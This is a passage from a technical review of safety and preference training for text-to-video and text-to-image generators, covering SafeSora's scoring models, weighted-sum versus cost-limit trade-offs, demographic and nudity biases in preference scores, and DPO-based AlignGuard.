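The difficult cases sent to people include some of the most unpleasant ones. To protect annotators, Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had already opted in to studies with harmful content, and used a tutorial to show them what kinds of sexual and violent images to expect. During the study, annotators saw only the prompt until they chose to reveal the image, and they could skip the image or leave the study at any point. The researchers also advised them to take breaks and pointed them to resources on mental well-being. The work took 37 minutes on average and paid $22.50, or about $36 an hour.

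If each pair went to one person, the average SafeSora annotator judged about 1,850 pairs and watched videos with a harm tag nearly 900 times. The paper prints its harmful frames in black and white, presumably to spare readers, but its account of working conditions covers only the annotators' qualifications, pay, hours and days off. Full-time staff may also find it harder to skip a video than someone doing a single online study, especially if their employer counts how many they complete.

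Protections for annotators can distort the data, and researchers should plan for this. People who volunteer for harmful content are probably less sensitive to it than average, and those who skip an image may be the ones it would have upset most. Suppose eight of ten annotators give an image an average score of 1, and the other two, who would have given it a 4, skip it. The recorded average will be 1.0 instead of 1.6. Researchers should keep the skip button, but they can record each skip and ask for a brief reason without making anyone look at the image.

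AI models could also reduce annotators' exposure to harmful material. GPT-4o was already fairly good at applying harm tags in 2024. If a model tagged every video first, researchers could warn annotators about what each video contains and divide the worst ones among more people. Annotators could also decline one kind of harm, such as cruelty to animals, and carry on with the rest.

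## Training scoring models and using them to improve outputs

Dai and colleagues trained three models on SafeSora to predict how its annotators would judge new videos. A moderation model labels a prompt and its video as safe or harmful, a reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores harm. The researchers then used the reward and cost models to pick training examples for a prompt refiner and a video generator.

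### Three models built on Video-LLaVA

The moderation, reward and cost models all start from Video-LLaVA, a model that writes text answers to questions about videos. Dai and colleagues replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word. The new layer outputs the probabilities of "safe" and "harmful" in the moderation model, and a single number in the reward and cost models. Training took under two hours on eight GPUs because the rest of the network was already trained on language and pictures.

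Each scoring model receives the prompt and eight evenly spaced frames, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. That covers every frame of a Hotshot-XL clip and half the frames of a VideoCrafter2 clip. In a ten-second video from a newer generator, the frames would be more than a second apart, so a brief act of violence could fall between them.

The moderation model learned from 23,580 labelled text-video pairs. The reward and cost models learned from 46,463 preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

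| Model | Agreement with annotators | What a simple guess would score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 82.94% | Unknown, perhaps 52% to 76% |
| Reward (helpfulness) | 65.29% | 50% |
| Cost (harm) | 72.41% | 50% |

The moderation figure is the highest and the hardest to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the share of harmful videos in the test set. If the test set had the same mix as the whole of SafeSora, always answering "safe" would score 76.29%, less than seven points below the model. However, the held-out videos that Dai and colleagues describe come only from safety-critical prompts. If all the videos tagged as harmful in SafeSora came from such prompts, always answering "harmful" would score about 52% on the held-out videos. The model would then avoid nearly two-thirds of the mistakes made by always giving that answer, compared with a little over a quarter of those made by always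 answering "safe" with the whole dataset's mix.

A single agreement figure also combines missed harms with false alarms. Because 52% of the videos are harmful, a model that missed a third of them but raised no false alarms would also score about 83%. And since the moderation model trained only on safety-critical prompts, its score is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag an ordinary video, such as one of a birthday party.

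Annotators had to choose one video in every pair, so random guessing would agree with them half the time. The reward model agreed with them on 65.29% of pairs, which is what you would get by knowing the answer for 31% of pairs and guessing on the rest. For the cost model, the equivalent share of known answers is 45%. With 5,228 held-out pairs, both results are too far above 50% to be due to chance.

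Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the annotators. If two annotators would agree on 75% of pairs, and all pairs were equally hard, a model that always predicted the typical annotator's choice would still match any one annotator only about 85% of the time. Dai and colleagues note that their figures are similar to the agreement between people in research on language models. SafeSora has only one answer per pair, so the dataset alone isn't enough to calculate the highest accuracy a model could reach.

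The cost model's test was easier than the reward model's. Under SafeSora's consistency rule, the untagged video always wins when exactly one video in a pair is tagged, so the cost model can get all of those pairs right just by detecting harm. Its agreement on pairs where neither video is tagged would be more informative, and may be close to 50%.

Both figures could also be too high for new prompts. SafeSora has about 3.5 preference pairs per prompt, and the paper gives only the number of pairs in the training and test sets. Unless the researchers kept all the pairs for each prompt in the same set, many of the test prompts were also in the training data, probably along with some of the same videos.

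### Comparing four generators

Dai and colleagues also used the reward and cost models to compare the four open generators, counting how often each one's video got the better score for the same prompt. By this measure, VideoCrafter2 was more helpful and less harmless, and ModelScope was the reverse.

They also trained a separate reward model for each of the four parts of helpfulness. VideoCrafter2 beat the other three models in 91% to 95% of comparisons on correctness, 70% to 90% on instruction following and 70% to 82% on aesthetics. On informativeness, it did about as well as VideoCrafter1 and Hotshot-XL.

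A scoring model that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank generators, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Systematic mistakes could still affect this comparison, because the scoring models were trained on SafeSora, which contains videos from VideoCrafter2 and Hotshot-XL but none from the other two generators, ModelScope and VideoCrafter1. ModelScope's low cost score could mean that its videos are milder, or partly that the cost model doesn't detect harm in them.

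### Best-of-N training, step by step

Best-of-N is a simple way to use a scoring model: generate several outputs, score them and keep the best. A company can show the best output to the user, but it then pays to generate the discarded ones every time. Dai and colleagues instead trained the generator on the best outputs, so that a single attempt would come closer to the best of several.

They began with the prompt refiner, a version of the language model Llama-2-7B. It first trained on SafeSora's existing pairs of original and rewritten prompts. Then, for each prompt in the training set, they repeated this loop:

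1. The refiner writes five new versions of the prompt.
2. VideoCrafter2 makes one video from each version and one from the original, six in all.
3. The reward and cost models score each video together with its text, and a weighted sum combines the two scores.
4. The refiner trains on the text that led to the winning video, as the answer it should have given.

Making the videos takes most of the time. VideoCrafter2 took about six seconds per video on the researchers' eight GPUs, so making six videos for each of roughly 9,000 training prompts would take about 90 hours.

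The third step may have a flaw. The paper seems to describe scoring each video against the rewritten prompt. If so, a refiner that changed a request for a battle into one for a picnic could earn a high helpfulness score for a good video of a picnic, which the user didn't ask for. Scoring every video against the user's original prompt would prevent this.

To fine-tune the VideoCrafter2 generator, Dai and colleagues first had the trained refiner rewrite each prompt to remove harmful content and add detail. VideoCrafter2 then made several videos from each rewritten prompt, starting from different noise. The researchers kept the videos with the highest combined scores and paired them with the original prompts. Training on these pairs teaches the generator to respond to a rough prompt more like it used to respond to a polished one. The training took less than an hour and a single pass through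 the data.

### Why harmlessness barely moved

After training, helpfulness scores had clearly risen, while harmlessness scores had hardly changed. The models that scored the results had also chosen the training examples, which makes the helpfulness gain less convincing, since the generator may have learned to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but annotators don't like. It also makes the lack of progress on harmlessness more significant, because the cost model's score should have been the easiest measure of harm to improve.

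Weak training can't fully explain this result, because the same training changed helpfulness. Inaccurate scoring can't fully explain it either, at least not in any simple way, because the cost model matched annotators' judgments more often than the reward model did.

On safety-critical prompts, annotators' helpfulness choices were almost unrelated to their harmlessness choices. Noise in the answers may hide some of the conflict between the two goals, but if the scores resemble the annotators' choices at all, using both scores to pick videos should have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

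The weights are a more likely cause. Dai and colleagues don't report them, and even equal weights can let one score dominate. Suppose that, among videos for the same prompt, reward scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and cost scores only 0.5, so the sum depends mostly on the reward. If the two scores are unrelated, choosing the best of six videos would improve helpfulness by about 1.2 standard deviations and harmlessness by about 0.3. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset for models that interpret images by rescaling the helpfulness and harmlessness scores to have the same average and spread before combining them. They used held-out data to choose the weight.

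A lack of safe candidates could also matter, especially for the generator. Its candidates for each prompt all come from the same rewritten text and differ only in their starting noise, so if that text still asks for a stabbing, the winning video will probably show one. The refiner had more room to improve because one of its five versions might leave out the stabbing.

Part of the problem may be dilution. About half of the prompts were ordinary, with little harm to remove, and only 24% of SafeSora's videos have a harm tag. If training lowered the cost score of harmful videos by 1.0 and left the others unchanged, the average for a set with that mix would fall by only 0.24.

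Someone with the candidate videos could easily test these explanations by rerunning the selection with a heavier weight on harm, training again, and reporting the results separately for safety-critical prompts. Dai and colleagues present their algorithms as a basic check that the data is useful, and say the algorithms have difficulty with the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### A weighted sum or a limit on cost

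If R is the reward, C is the cost and a higher cost means more harm, a weighted sum gives each video the score

$$S = R - \lambda C$$

where λ (lambda) sets how much harm counts. Suppose a generator makes three videos for one prompt. A is helpful but harmful, B is fairly helpful and acceptable, and C is very safe and nearly useless. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Cost at most 0? |
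|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | **1.70** | 0.50 | −2.50 | No |
| B | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.28 | **1.60** | 2.40 | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.30 | 1.10 | **3.10** | Yes |

The sum is highest for A when λ is 0.2, B when it is 1 and C when it is 3. The choice changes at about 0.42 and 1.83, but these values would differ for another prompt, so a weight that works here may select a harmful video elsewhere. A heavy weight also wastes helpfulness, since choosing C over B at λ = 3 loses nearly all of B's helpfulness for extra safety when B is already acceptable.

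The alternative is to set a limit on cost, discarding every video above 0 and choosing the most helpful of the rest, which is B. Being further below the limit gives a video no advantage, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for exceeding it.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), the language-model project whose split between helpfulness and harmlessness SafeSora copies, uses a limit, but a looser one. It applies to the average cost of everything the model produces. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as

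$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where E means the average and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Training turns this back into a weighted sum, R − λ(C − d), but λ is no longer fixed. The algorithm alternates between updating the model and updating λ, using a running average of recent costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which adapts the method to models that answer questions about images, gives the update as

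$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here α is a small step size, and J_C is the average cost when the limit is zero. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5, λ rises to 1.05. If the average cost is −0.4, λ falls to 0.96. The developer decides how much harm is acceptable, and training adjusts the weight λ toward a value that meets that limit.

A limit on average cost can still allow individual videos that exceed it. A generator that made video A 21% of the time and video B otherwise would have an average cost of almost zero. Its average reward would be 1.37, compared with 1.2 for always making B, so the formula would favour the mixture. Across prompts, many very safe garden videos could offset some gory ones. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) distinguishes average limits from pointwise ones, which apply to each sample separately.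 A pointwise limit is easy to apply with best-of-N, since the developer is already scoring each video. When no candidate passes, the developer can drop the prompt or supply a safe example.

### What zero cost means

Any such limit needs a cost score with a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss can't provide. Adding a constant to every cost wouldn't change how the weighted sum ranks the videos, but it could put all three over the limit.

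Safe RLHF deals with this by also asking whether each answer is safe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, its loss for the cost model has extra terms:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C_{\text{worse}}-C_{\text{safer}}\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{worse}}\,C_{\text{worse}}\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{safer}}\,C_{\text{safer}}\big)$$

The sign s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. At a cost of 1.5, the sign term adds only 0.20 to the loss for an unsafe answer but 1.70 for a safe one. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

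Dai and colleagues describe only the pairwise part of the loss for SafeSora's cost model, so a cost limit of zero would be arbitrary. The dataset's harm tags could be used to fix this because they show whether annotators found each video safe.

A quicker solution would be to discard every candidate the moderation model classifies as harmful and rank the others by reward. If half the candidates are harmful and the model misclassifies 17% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, about 17% of the videos that pass would be harmful, down from 50%. That is still a lot, but this filtering would push the generator towards safety much more strongly than the weighted sum seems to have done.

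Even with a proper zero, a limit is only as reliable as the cost model behind it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method replaces the limit on the average with one that should hold with high probability. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is writing. A guarantee about the cost score can't cover harms that the cost model doesn't recognise.

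Another option is to set the weights when the model is used. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, trained a language model that receives the weights along with the prompt, so one model can serve several trade-offs. They found that with the best earlier method of this type, answers written under different weights often got overlapping scores, so changing the weights didn't reliably change the answers. They added a training term that rewards the model for giving distinguishable answers under different weights. This could let a company serve both a children's app and a film studio with one video generator, though the company would have to control who sets the weights.

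### Little of this has reached video generators

Published research on video has hardly followed up on SafeSora's experiment. In *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) surveyed how researchers adjust video generators after their main training. They list 39 methods based on preferences, rewards or reinforcement learning. The methods they describe in detail mostly aim to improve motion, physical realism, character consistency or picture quality. They include SafeSora among training datasets but say that researchers rarely use such datasets to train generators directly. They conclude that the field lacks a strong body of work on training video generators for safety.

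Most of the safety methods in Li and colleagues' survey involve no training. They detect risky requests or steer the generator away from unsafe concepts during generation. *Pulling The REINS* (2026), for example, cites SafeSora but steers the internal representations of video generators without training the generators. The survey cites only one safety method that trains the generator, and that method erases concepts rather than learning from preferences.

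*VPO* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest successor to SafeSora's refiner, trained with separate feedback on safety and quality but without SafeSora's data. The researchers took about 20,000 prompts from VidProM, of which about 2,000 raised safety concerns, and first trained a language model on rewrites that GPT-4o had written, criticised and corrected. The model then wrote four versions of each prompt. If GPT-4o found a version harmful, inaccurate or vague, it wrote a corrected one, and the two became a preference pair. The researchers generated videos from the versions that passed this check and scored the videos with VisionReward. Two versions formed a pair if their videos' scores differed by more than 0.5. The researchers then trained the refiner on both kinds of pair with DPO.

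This procedure is more like a limit than a weighted sum, because a prompt has to pass the safety check before the quality of its video counts. It seems to have worked better than SafeSora's sum. When people rated videos made from 200 T2VSafetyBench prompts, a substantially larger share were completely safe when the trained refiner had rewritten the prompts than when GLM-4 or GPT-4o had done so after being given a few examples. In a separate test on 500 real requests, 5.4% of GLM-4's rewrites were unsafe, compared with 2.4% of GPT-4o's and 0.4% to 0.6% of the trained refiner's. GPT-4o judged the second test and had also supplied the training data, so the human ratings are better evidence.

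The comparison is imperfect because Cheng and colleagues also used a newer language model, a different generator and hand-picked principles. Most of the safety gain on the 500 requests seems to come from the first stage, before any preference training. After that stage, only four of the 500 rewritten prompts (0.8%) were unsafe, and preference training removed one or two of those.

The refiner's safety feedback also covers only the text. Only VisionReward scored the videos, and its safety questions have zero weight for video. If a harmless prompt produced a disturbing clip, the training would not discourage it. In one example, the refiner turned a request for a hospital full of wounded patients into a calm scene of professionals at work. But like a prompt filter, it leaves the generator unchanged.

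Work on images has gone further than work on video. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) uses a reward model to choose the best of several outputs. It shows safer results for two image generators, but only better quality for the video generator VideoCrafter2. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to an image generator without a learned reward model. The method shifts an unsafe prompt towards a safe alternative before scoring the image, which rewards the generator for matching the safe version.

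Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the image generator unchanged and train a small network to steer it while it removes noise. Every few steps, the network receives an estimate of how unsafe the finished image will be and sets how strongly to push the image away from unsafe content. The network's final reward is a weighted sum that adds scores for aesthetics and for matching the prompt and subtracts a score for unsafe content. Automatic classifiers rather than annotators score the outputs. Because the prompt-matching score uses the original prompt, fulfilling a violent request raises both that score and the penalty for unsafe content, a conflict that also occurs in SafeSora.

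Video may lag behind partly because every round of training needs many new videos. Li and colleagues add that a single score for a whole clip gives little information about which denoising steps went wrong. Companies may also train their video generators on harm scores without publishing the details. But SafeSora's data and the generator it was tested on are public, and repeating the best-of-N experiment with more weight on harm, or a limit on it, would need no new annotations.

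## How preferences about quality can add harm

SafeSora at least tried to weigh harm against helpfulness, but many image generators are tuned with a single score for how much people like a picture, and harm has little or no influence on that score. In recent tests, optimising for such scores led to more nudity, and often made the people in the pictures whiter, younger and better-looking than requested.

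Most of these tests involve three scoring models. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, where users chose between images made from their own prompts. HPS (Human Preference Score) was trained on annotators' rankings in the HPD datasets. ImageReward was trained on rankings by annotators who also rated harmlessness. PickScore and HPS are retrained versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that measures how well an image matches a caption.

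### Searching for noise that scores well

Some of the researchers who had audited Pick-a-Pic in 2024 later tested the scoring models themselves. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, left the generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts. They used an existing method called ReNO, which makes an image, scores it, works out how small changes to the noise would affect the score, and moves the noise in the direction that raises it:

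$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\big(\nabla K(z) + \lambda\,\nabla R(z, p)\big)$$

Here z is the current noise, p is the prompt, and R is the score of the image that the generator makes from them. ∇ gives the change in the noise that raises a quantity fastest. K regularises the noise, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight of the score. The researchers repeated the step 100 times for each image. The prompt stays the same, so raising a score that measured only quality should sharpen the picture or repair a hand without removing anyone's clothes.

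To test for sexualisation, they wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combining two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations. A classifier sorted each image into neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted everything above neutral as flagged. They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin below the face:

$$\text{skin exposure} = \frac{\text{body skin}}{\text{body skin} + \text{face} + \text{clothes} + \text{hair}}$$

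If body skin covers 25% of the area a person takes up, skin exposure is 0.25. Swapping trousers for shorts might raise it to 0.45 without the classifier flagging anything.

PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The increase in skin exposure was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. In some published examples, clothes disappear as the score rises. ImageReward produced a similar gender gap in flagged images on one of the three generators, so asking annotators about harmlessness didn't fully prevent the problem.

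The 19 points measure how far the score can pull an image, not how often a user would see the result, because a hundred rounds of searching can find noise that a random draw would almost never produce. The generators were also small models that make an image in a single step, and they may behave differently from the slower models they imitate. The classifier might flag a woman in swimwear more readily than a man showing as much skin. But the skin measure doesn't involve such a judgement and shows nearly the same gap, so the classifier probably isn't the main cause.

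### Changing who is in the picture

In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named a job but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor". They first searched for noise that would make the generator produce a person of a particular race and gender from that prompt, such as a Black female doctor. Then they optimised the noise for each score and checked whether the image still showed a Black woman.

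Optimising images with ImageReward or HPS often changed the subject's apparent race. With both models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White after optimisation. Across all the non-White groups, the share that became White was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of White subjects nearly always stayed White. Optimisation with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

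This set-up could exaggerate the drift. The researchers had to search for the starting noise because the generators rarely draw such people unprompted, and any change to this unusual noise might bring back the people the generators usually draw. But the researchers also ran the optimisation in reverse, to minimise the scores, and the non-White subjects then mostly kept their race. If any change to the noise were enough to cause the drift, the reversed run should also have made them look White.

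The classifier is a more awkward problem because it used CLIP to compare each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, and HPS is also built on CLIP. Optimising for HPS might therefore change features that affect CLIP's classification more than they would affect a person's judgement of the picture. The percentages for different scores also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers kept ReNO's default weights, which may optimise one score more strongly than another.

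They also scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the caption was an insult such as "dishonest". Scores for jobs tended to follow the American labour market, with women's faces scoring higher in jobs held mostly by women. But men's faces scored higher in a substantial number of those jobs, whereas women's faces didn't score higher in mostly male ones.

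### When training changes the generator

Developers more often use preferences to change the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The effect on nudity was much smaller in the one comparison of this kind, which tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after training on Pick-a-Pic's second version (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024). On prompts from the same dataset, a safety checker flagged 4.4% of images before training and 5.4% afterwards. With a few thousand images per model, this difference could be due to chance.

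If anything, the method should have made matters worse. It labels an image desirable if a user preferred it at least once, rather than comparing images in pairs, so an explicit image that was preferred to another explicit image counts as one to imitate. But the paper doesn't report the rates for men and women separately, so the average could hide a rise concentrated among women.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender bias in video generation from the preference data to the finished generator. They trained copies of a fast version of VideoCrafter2 to raise different image scores on their video frames. They then prompted each copy for videos of people doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading, specifying the person's ethnicity but not their gender. Three AI models judged whether each video showed a man or a woman, and agreed closely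 with people on a sample of 400.

The researchers also measured each score's own gender bias by comparing its average for still images of men with its average for still images of women in the same situations. The table gives this gap in standard deviations, and the paper's gender score converted to the share of videos showing men.

| Score used in training | The score's own leaning | Videos showing men |
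|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPS version 2.0 | 0.60 towards men | 96% |
| HPS version 2.1 | 0.10 towards women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 towards women | 69% |
| Built to favour men | 1.53 towards men | 98% |
| Built to favour women | 0.74 towards women | 65% |

In every row, the generator shifted in the direction its score leans, but the size of the shift didn't match the size of the leaning. HPS 2.1 leans towards women by only 0.10, which is within the margin of error of CLIP's leaning, yet it moved the generator further towards women than the score built to favour them. Cai and colleagues chose not to build a neutral score because they expected it to reinforce the existing bias towards men. The result for HPS 2.1, which is close to neutral, makes that doubtful. Training on CLIP's own score would have been a useful check.

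Other parts of the training also matter. T2V-Turbo, a published generator that also started from VideoCrafter2, used HPS 2.1 and two models that score how well a video matches its text. The share of men in its videos rose from 88% to 92%.

The paper also reports large falls in the over-representation of White people, but these seem to come from how it calculates over-representation. It compares each group's share with an even split among only the groups that appeared, so the benchmark changes when a group disappears. The reported figures imply that about 89% of the people were White before training on the three existing scores, and between 87% and 93% afterwards. With so few non-White people to begin with, the generator could show little of the whitening that Abdel Magid and colleagues found.

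The two studies found different results for HPS. In the video study's test on still images, HPS version 2.0 scored images of White people lowest of seven ethnic groups, and neither version scored them highest. Those images showed whole scenes made by one generator, whereas the image study used matched sets that included close-up faces. A claim that a score "favours White people" should therefore specify the kind of picture.

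### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first asked 47 participants to each rank 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was.

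Comparing only the two real photographs in each set removes most differences in technical quality, and participants still tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics), but the effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their earlier choices.

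The researchers then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. When they matched attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. They had picked the faces to demonstrate the effect, so the gap doesn't measure the distortion in any real leaderboard.

To see whether scoring models have the same bias, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face images one attribute at a time, making 16,000 versions. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five preference-trained models:

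| Scoring model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest correlation overall |
|---|---|---|
| HPS 2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Not in the top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP (control) | Not in the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

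Neither control, CLIP or LAION-Aesthetics, was trained on people's choices between images, but CLIP is the cleaner one because LAION-Aesthetics was trained on people's ratings of how good pictures look. Editing one attribute can accidentally change others, so the researchers also scored real photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real images. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

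Optimising for these scores then changes the faces. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator produced images with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of noise optimisation with HPS 2.1, the average rose to 0.87. Although the score is supposed to reward matching the prompt, optimising for it made these images match the prompt less well.

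In a related test on 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and most changes in apparent age made the person younger. Mannering and colleagues also trained the weights of two generators, which the image study did not do. Predicted attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became younger and more often female. In the generator trained with PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White. These results make it less likely that the demographic drift comes only from searching for noise.

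### Where the bias comes from

Annotators' taste explains the bias toward attractive faces well. People favour such faces when judging real photographs, and models trained on people's choices do too. CLIP can't be the source of the bias, because it scores faces with more lipstick lower, while PickScore, a version of CLIP retrained on such choices, scores them higher.

Taste is a weaker explanation for the nudity, because none of these studies asked people whether they prefer less clothing when the prompt doesn't mention it. The people who wrote the prompts are a likelier cause. Abdel Magid and colleagues found explicit requests in Pick-a-Pic. If the users who made those requests chose the more explicit image, PickScore could learn to score nudity higher in general. Pairs in which both images are equally explicit would not have this effect. PickScore also receives the prompt, so it could in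 principle learn to reward nudity only when the prompt requests it.

CLIP probably contributes to the racial drift, because it turned 36.2% of non-White subjects White without any preference training. But it can't explain all of the drift, because ImageReward builds on a different model, BLIP, and had a much stronger effect. The generators behind the preference datasets may also have drawn White faces with fewer distortions. If so, annotators who cared only about quality would have chosen White faces more often, and a model trained on their choices could learn to use race as a sign of quality.

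The preference data are too limited to settle this. Cai and colleagues found that people choosing between a man and a woman favoured men in 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and women in 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. If a coin toss decided each activity, women would be favoured in 11 or more of the 18 about a quarter of the time. Two scores that Cai and colleagues built themselves are better evidence that people's choices affect which gender a generator shows. Both started from CLIP and used the same pairs of men and women, with the labels reversed for one of them. The resulting generators showed men in 98% and 65% of videos. But every label in a set favoured the same gender, which would not happen with real annotators.

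A few experiments could separate the causes. Researchers could retrain PickScore on the same images with the winners shuffled at random. If optimising for the new score still removed women's clothing, the annotators' choices couldn't be the cause. Researchers could also remove every pair with an explicit prompt or image and see whether the 19-point rise shrinks, or train on identical preferences from two different starting models to measure CLIP's contribution. To test annotators' taste directly, they could show them two versions of a picture that differ only in clothing, with an ordinary prompt.

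### What developers could change

The easiest remedy, asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference, reduced the attractiveness bias but didn't remove it. ImageReward's instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste, and its scores had the weakest link with attractiveness, though its different starting model could also explain the weak link.

Mannering and colleagues also correct the score afterwards. They predict each face's attractiveness A and adjust the original score S:

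$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the two β values so that the new score carries as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the old one. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They haven't trained a generator on the new score, and optimisation might exploit mistakes in the attractiveness predictor, which was right about 81% of the time on a simple attractive-or-not test.

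Cai and colleagues propose counteracting a generator's bias with a score biased in the opposite direction. This worked in their tests, but how biased the score should be depends on the generator, and too much would create the opposite bias. They acknowledge that the same method can be used to remove a group from the pictures on purpose.

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* suggests reducing nudity by filtering inappropriate content out of the preference data. A separate harm score like SafeSora's should help too, as long as a high quality score can't outweigh it. Neither would stop training from turning a Black doctor into a White one, because a picture of a White doctor isn't harmful in itself. As with stereotypes, catching that change would require comparing many images, in this case from before and after training.

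## Training directly on pairs of safe and harmful images

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate scoring model whose mistakes the generator could learn to exploit. When the aim is to reduce harm, each pair usually consists of a harmful image and a safe alternative, and the generator learns to favour the safe one even if the prompt asks for the harmful one.

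### The DPO loss

DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but the scores come from the generator itself. Suppose a developer wants images that earn a high reward R from a generator that stays close to the original one. The best compromise takes the original generator's probability for each image, multiplies it by e^(R/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β sets how much staying close matters. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two generators:

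$$R(x,p) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x \mid p)}{P_{\text{frozen}}(x \mid p)} + \text{constant}$$

An image x has a high reward if the new generator is more likely than a frozen copy of the original to make it from the prompt p. The reward also includes a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both images in a pair have the same prompt.

A diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of a finished image, because many denoising paths lead to the same picture. Wallace and colleagues got round this by using the denoising error, in a derivation that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Diffusion-SDPO*. Each denoising step follows a bell curve, and the log of a bell curve's probability falls in proportion to the squared error. The training program therefore adds noise ε to an image and measures how badly each generator predicts it. The difference between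 the two errors is

$$D(x) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, p)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, p)\rVert^2$$

If D is negative, the new generator has become better than the original at restoring that image. With x⁺ for the preferred image and x⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,D(x^+) - D(x^-)\,]\big)$$

At the start of training, the two generators are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 50, and training lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.02 and raises it on the rejected image by 0.02. The bracket is then −0.04, the input to σ is 2, and the loss is 0.13. The pair's influence on training has also dropped to about a quarter of its initial strength. With β at 500, changes of only 0.002 would reduce the loss and the pair's influence by the same amount, which is why a higher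 β keeps the generator closer to the original.

The generator makes pictures by removing noise, starting from random noise. Raising its error on a gory picture makes it worse at restoring that picture from a noisy copy when the prompt asks for gore, so it is less likely to generate a similar one from random noise.

### How AlignGuard works

Liu and colleagues built CoProV2's pairs automatically for this kind of training. Their method, first released as SafetyDPO and later renamed AlignGuard, adds two DPO losses that use the same two images but different prompts.

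The first loss gives the generator the harmful prompt and favours the safe image. Asked for the fight in the car park, the generator should move towards the picture of the men chatting. Too much of this could teach it to ignore prompts in general, so the second loss makes the same comparison with the safe prompt, for which the safe image is also the accurate one. Without the second loss, the share of unsafe images rose from 0.07 to 0.16 and both measures of image quality got worse. (The paper's text reverses the direction of the quality scores, but its table is clear.)

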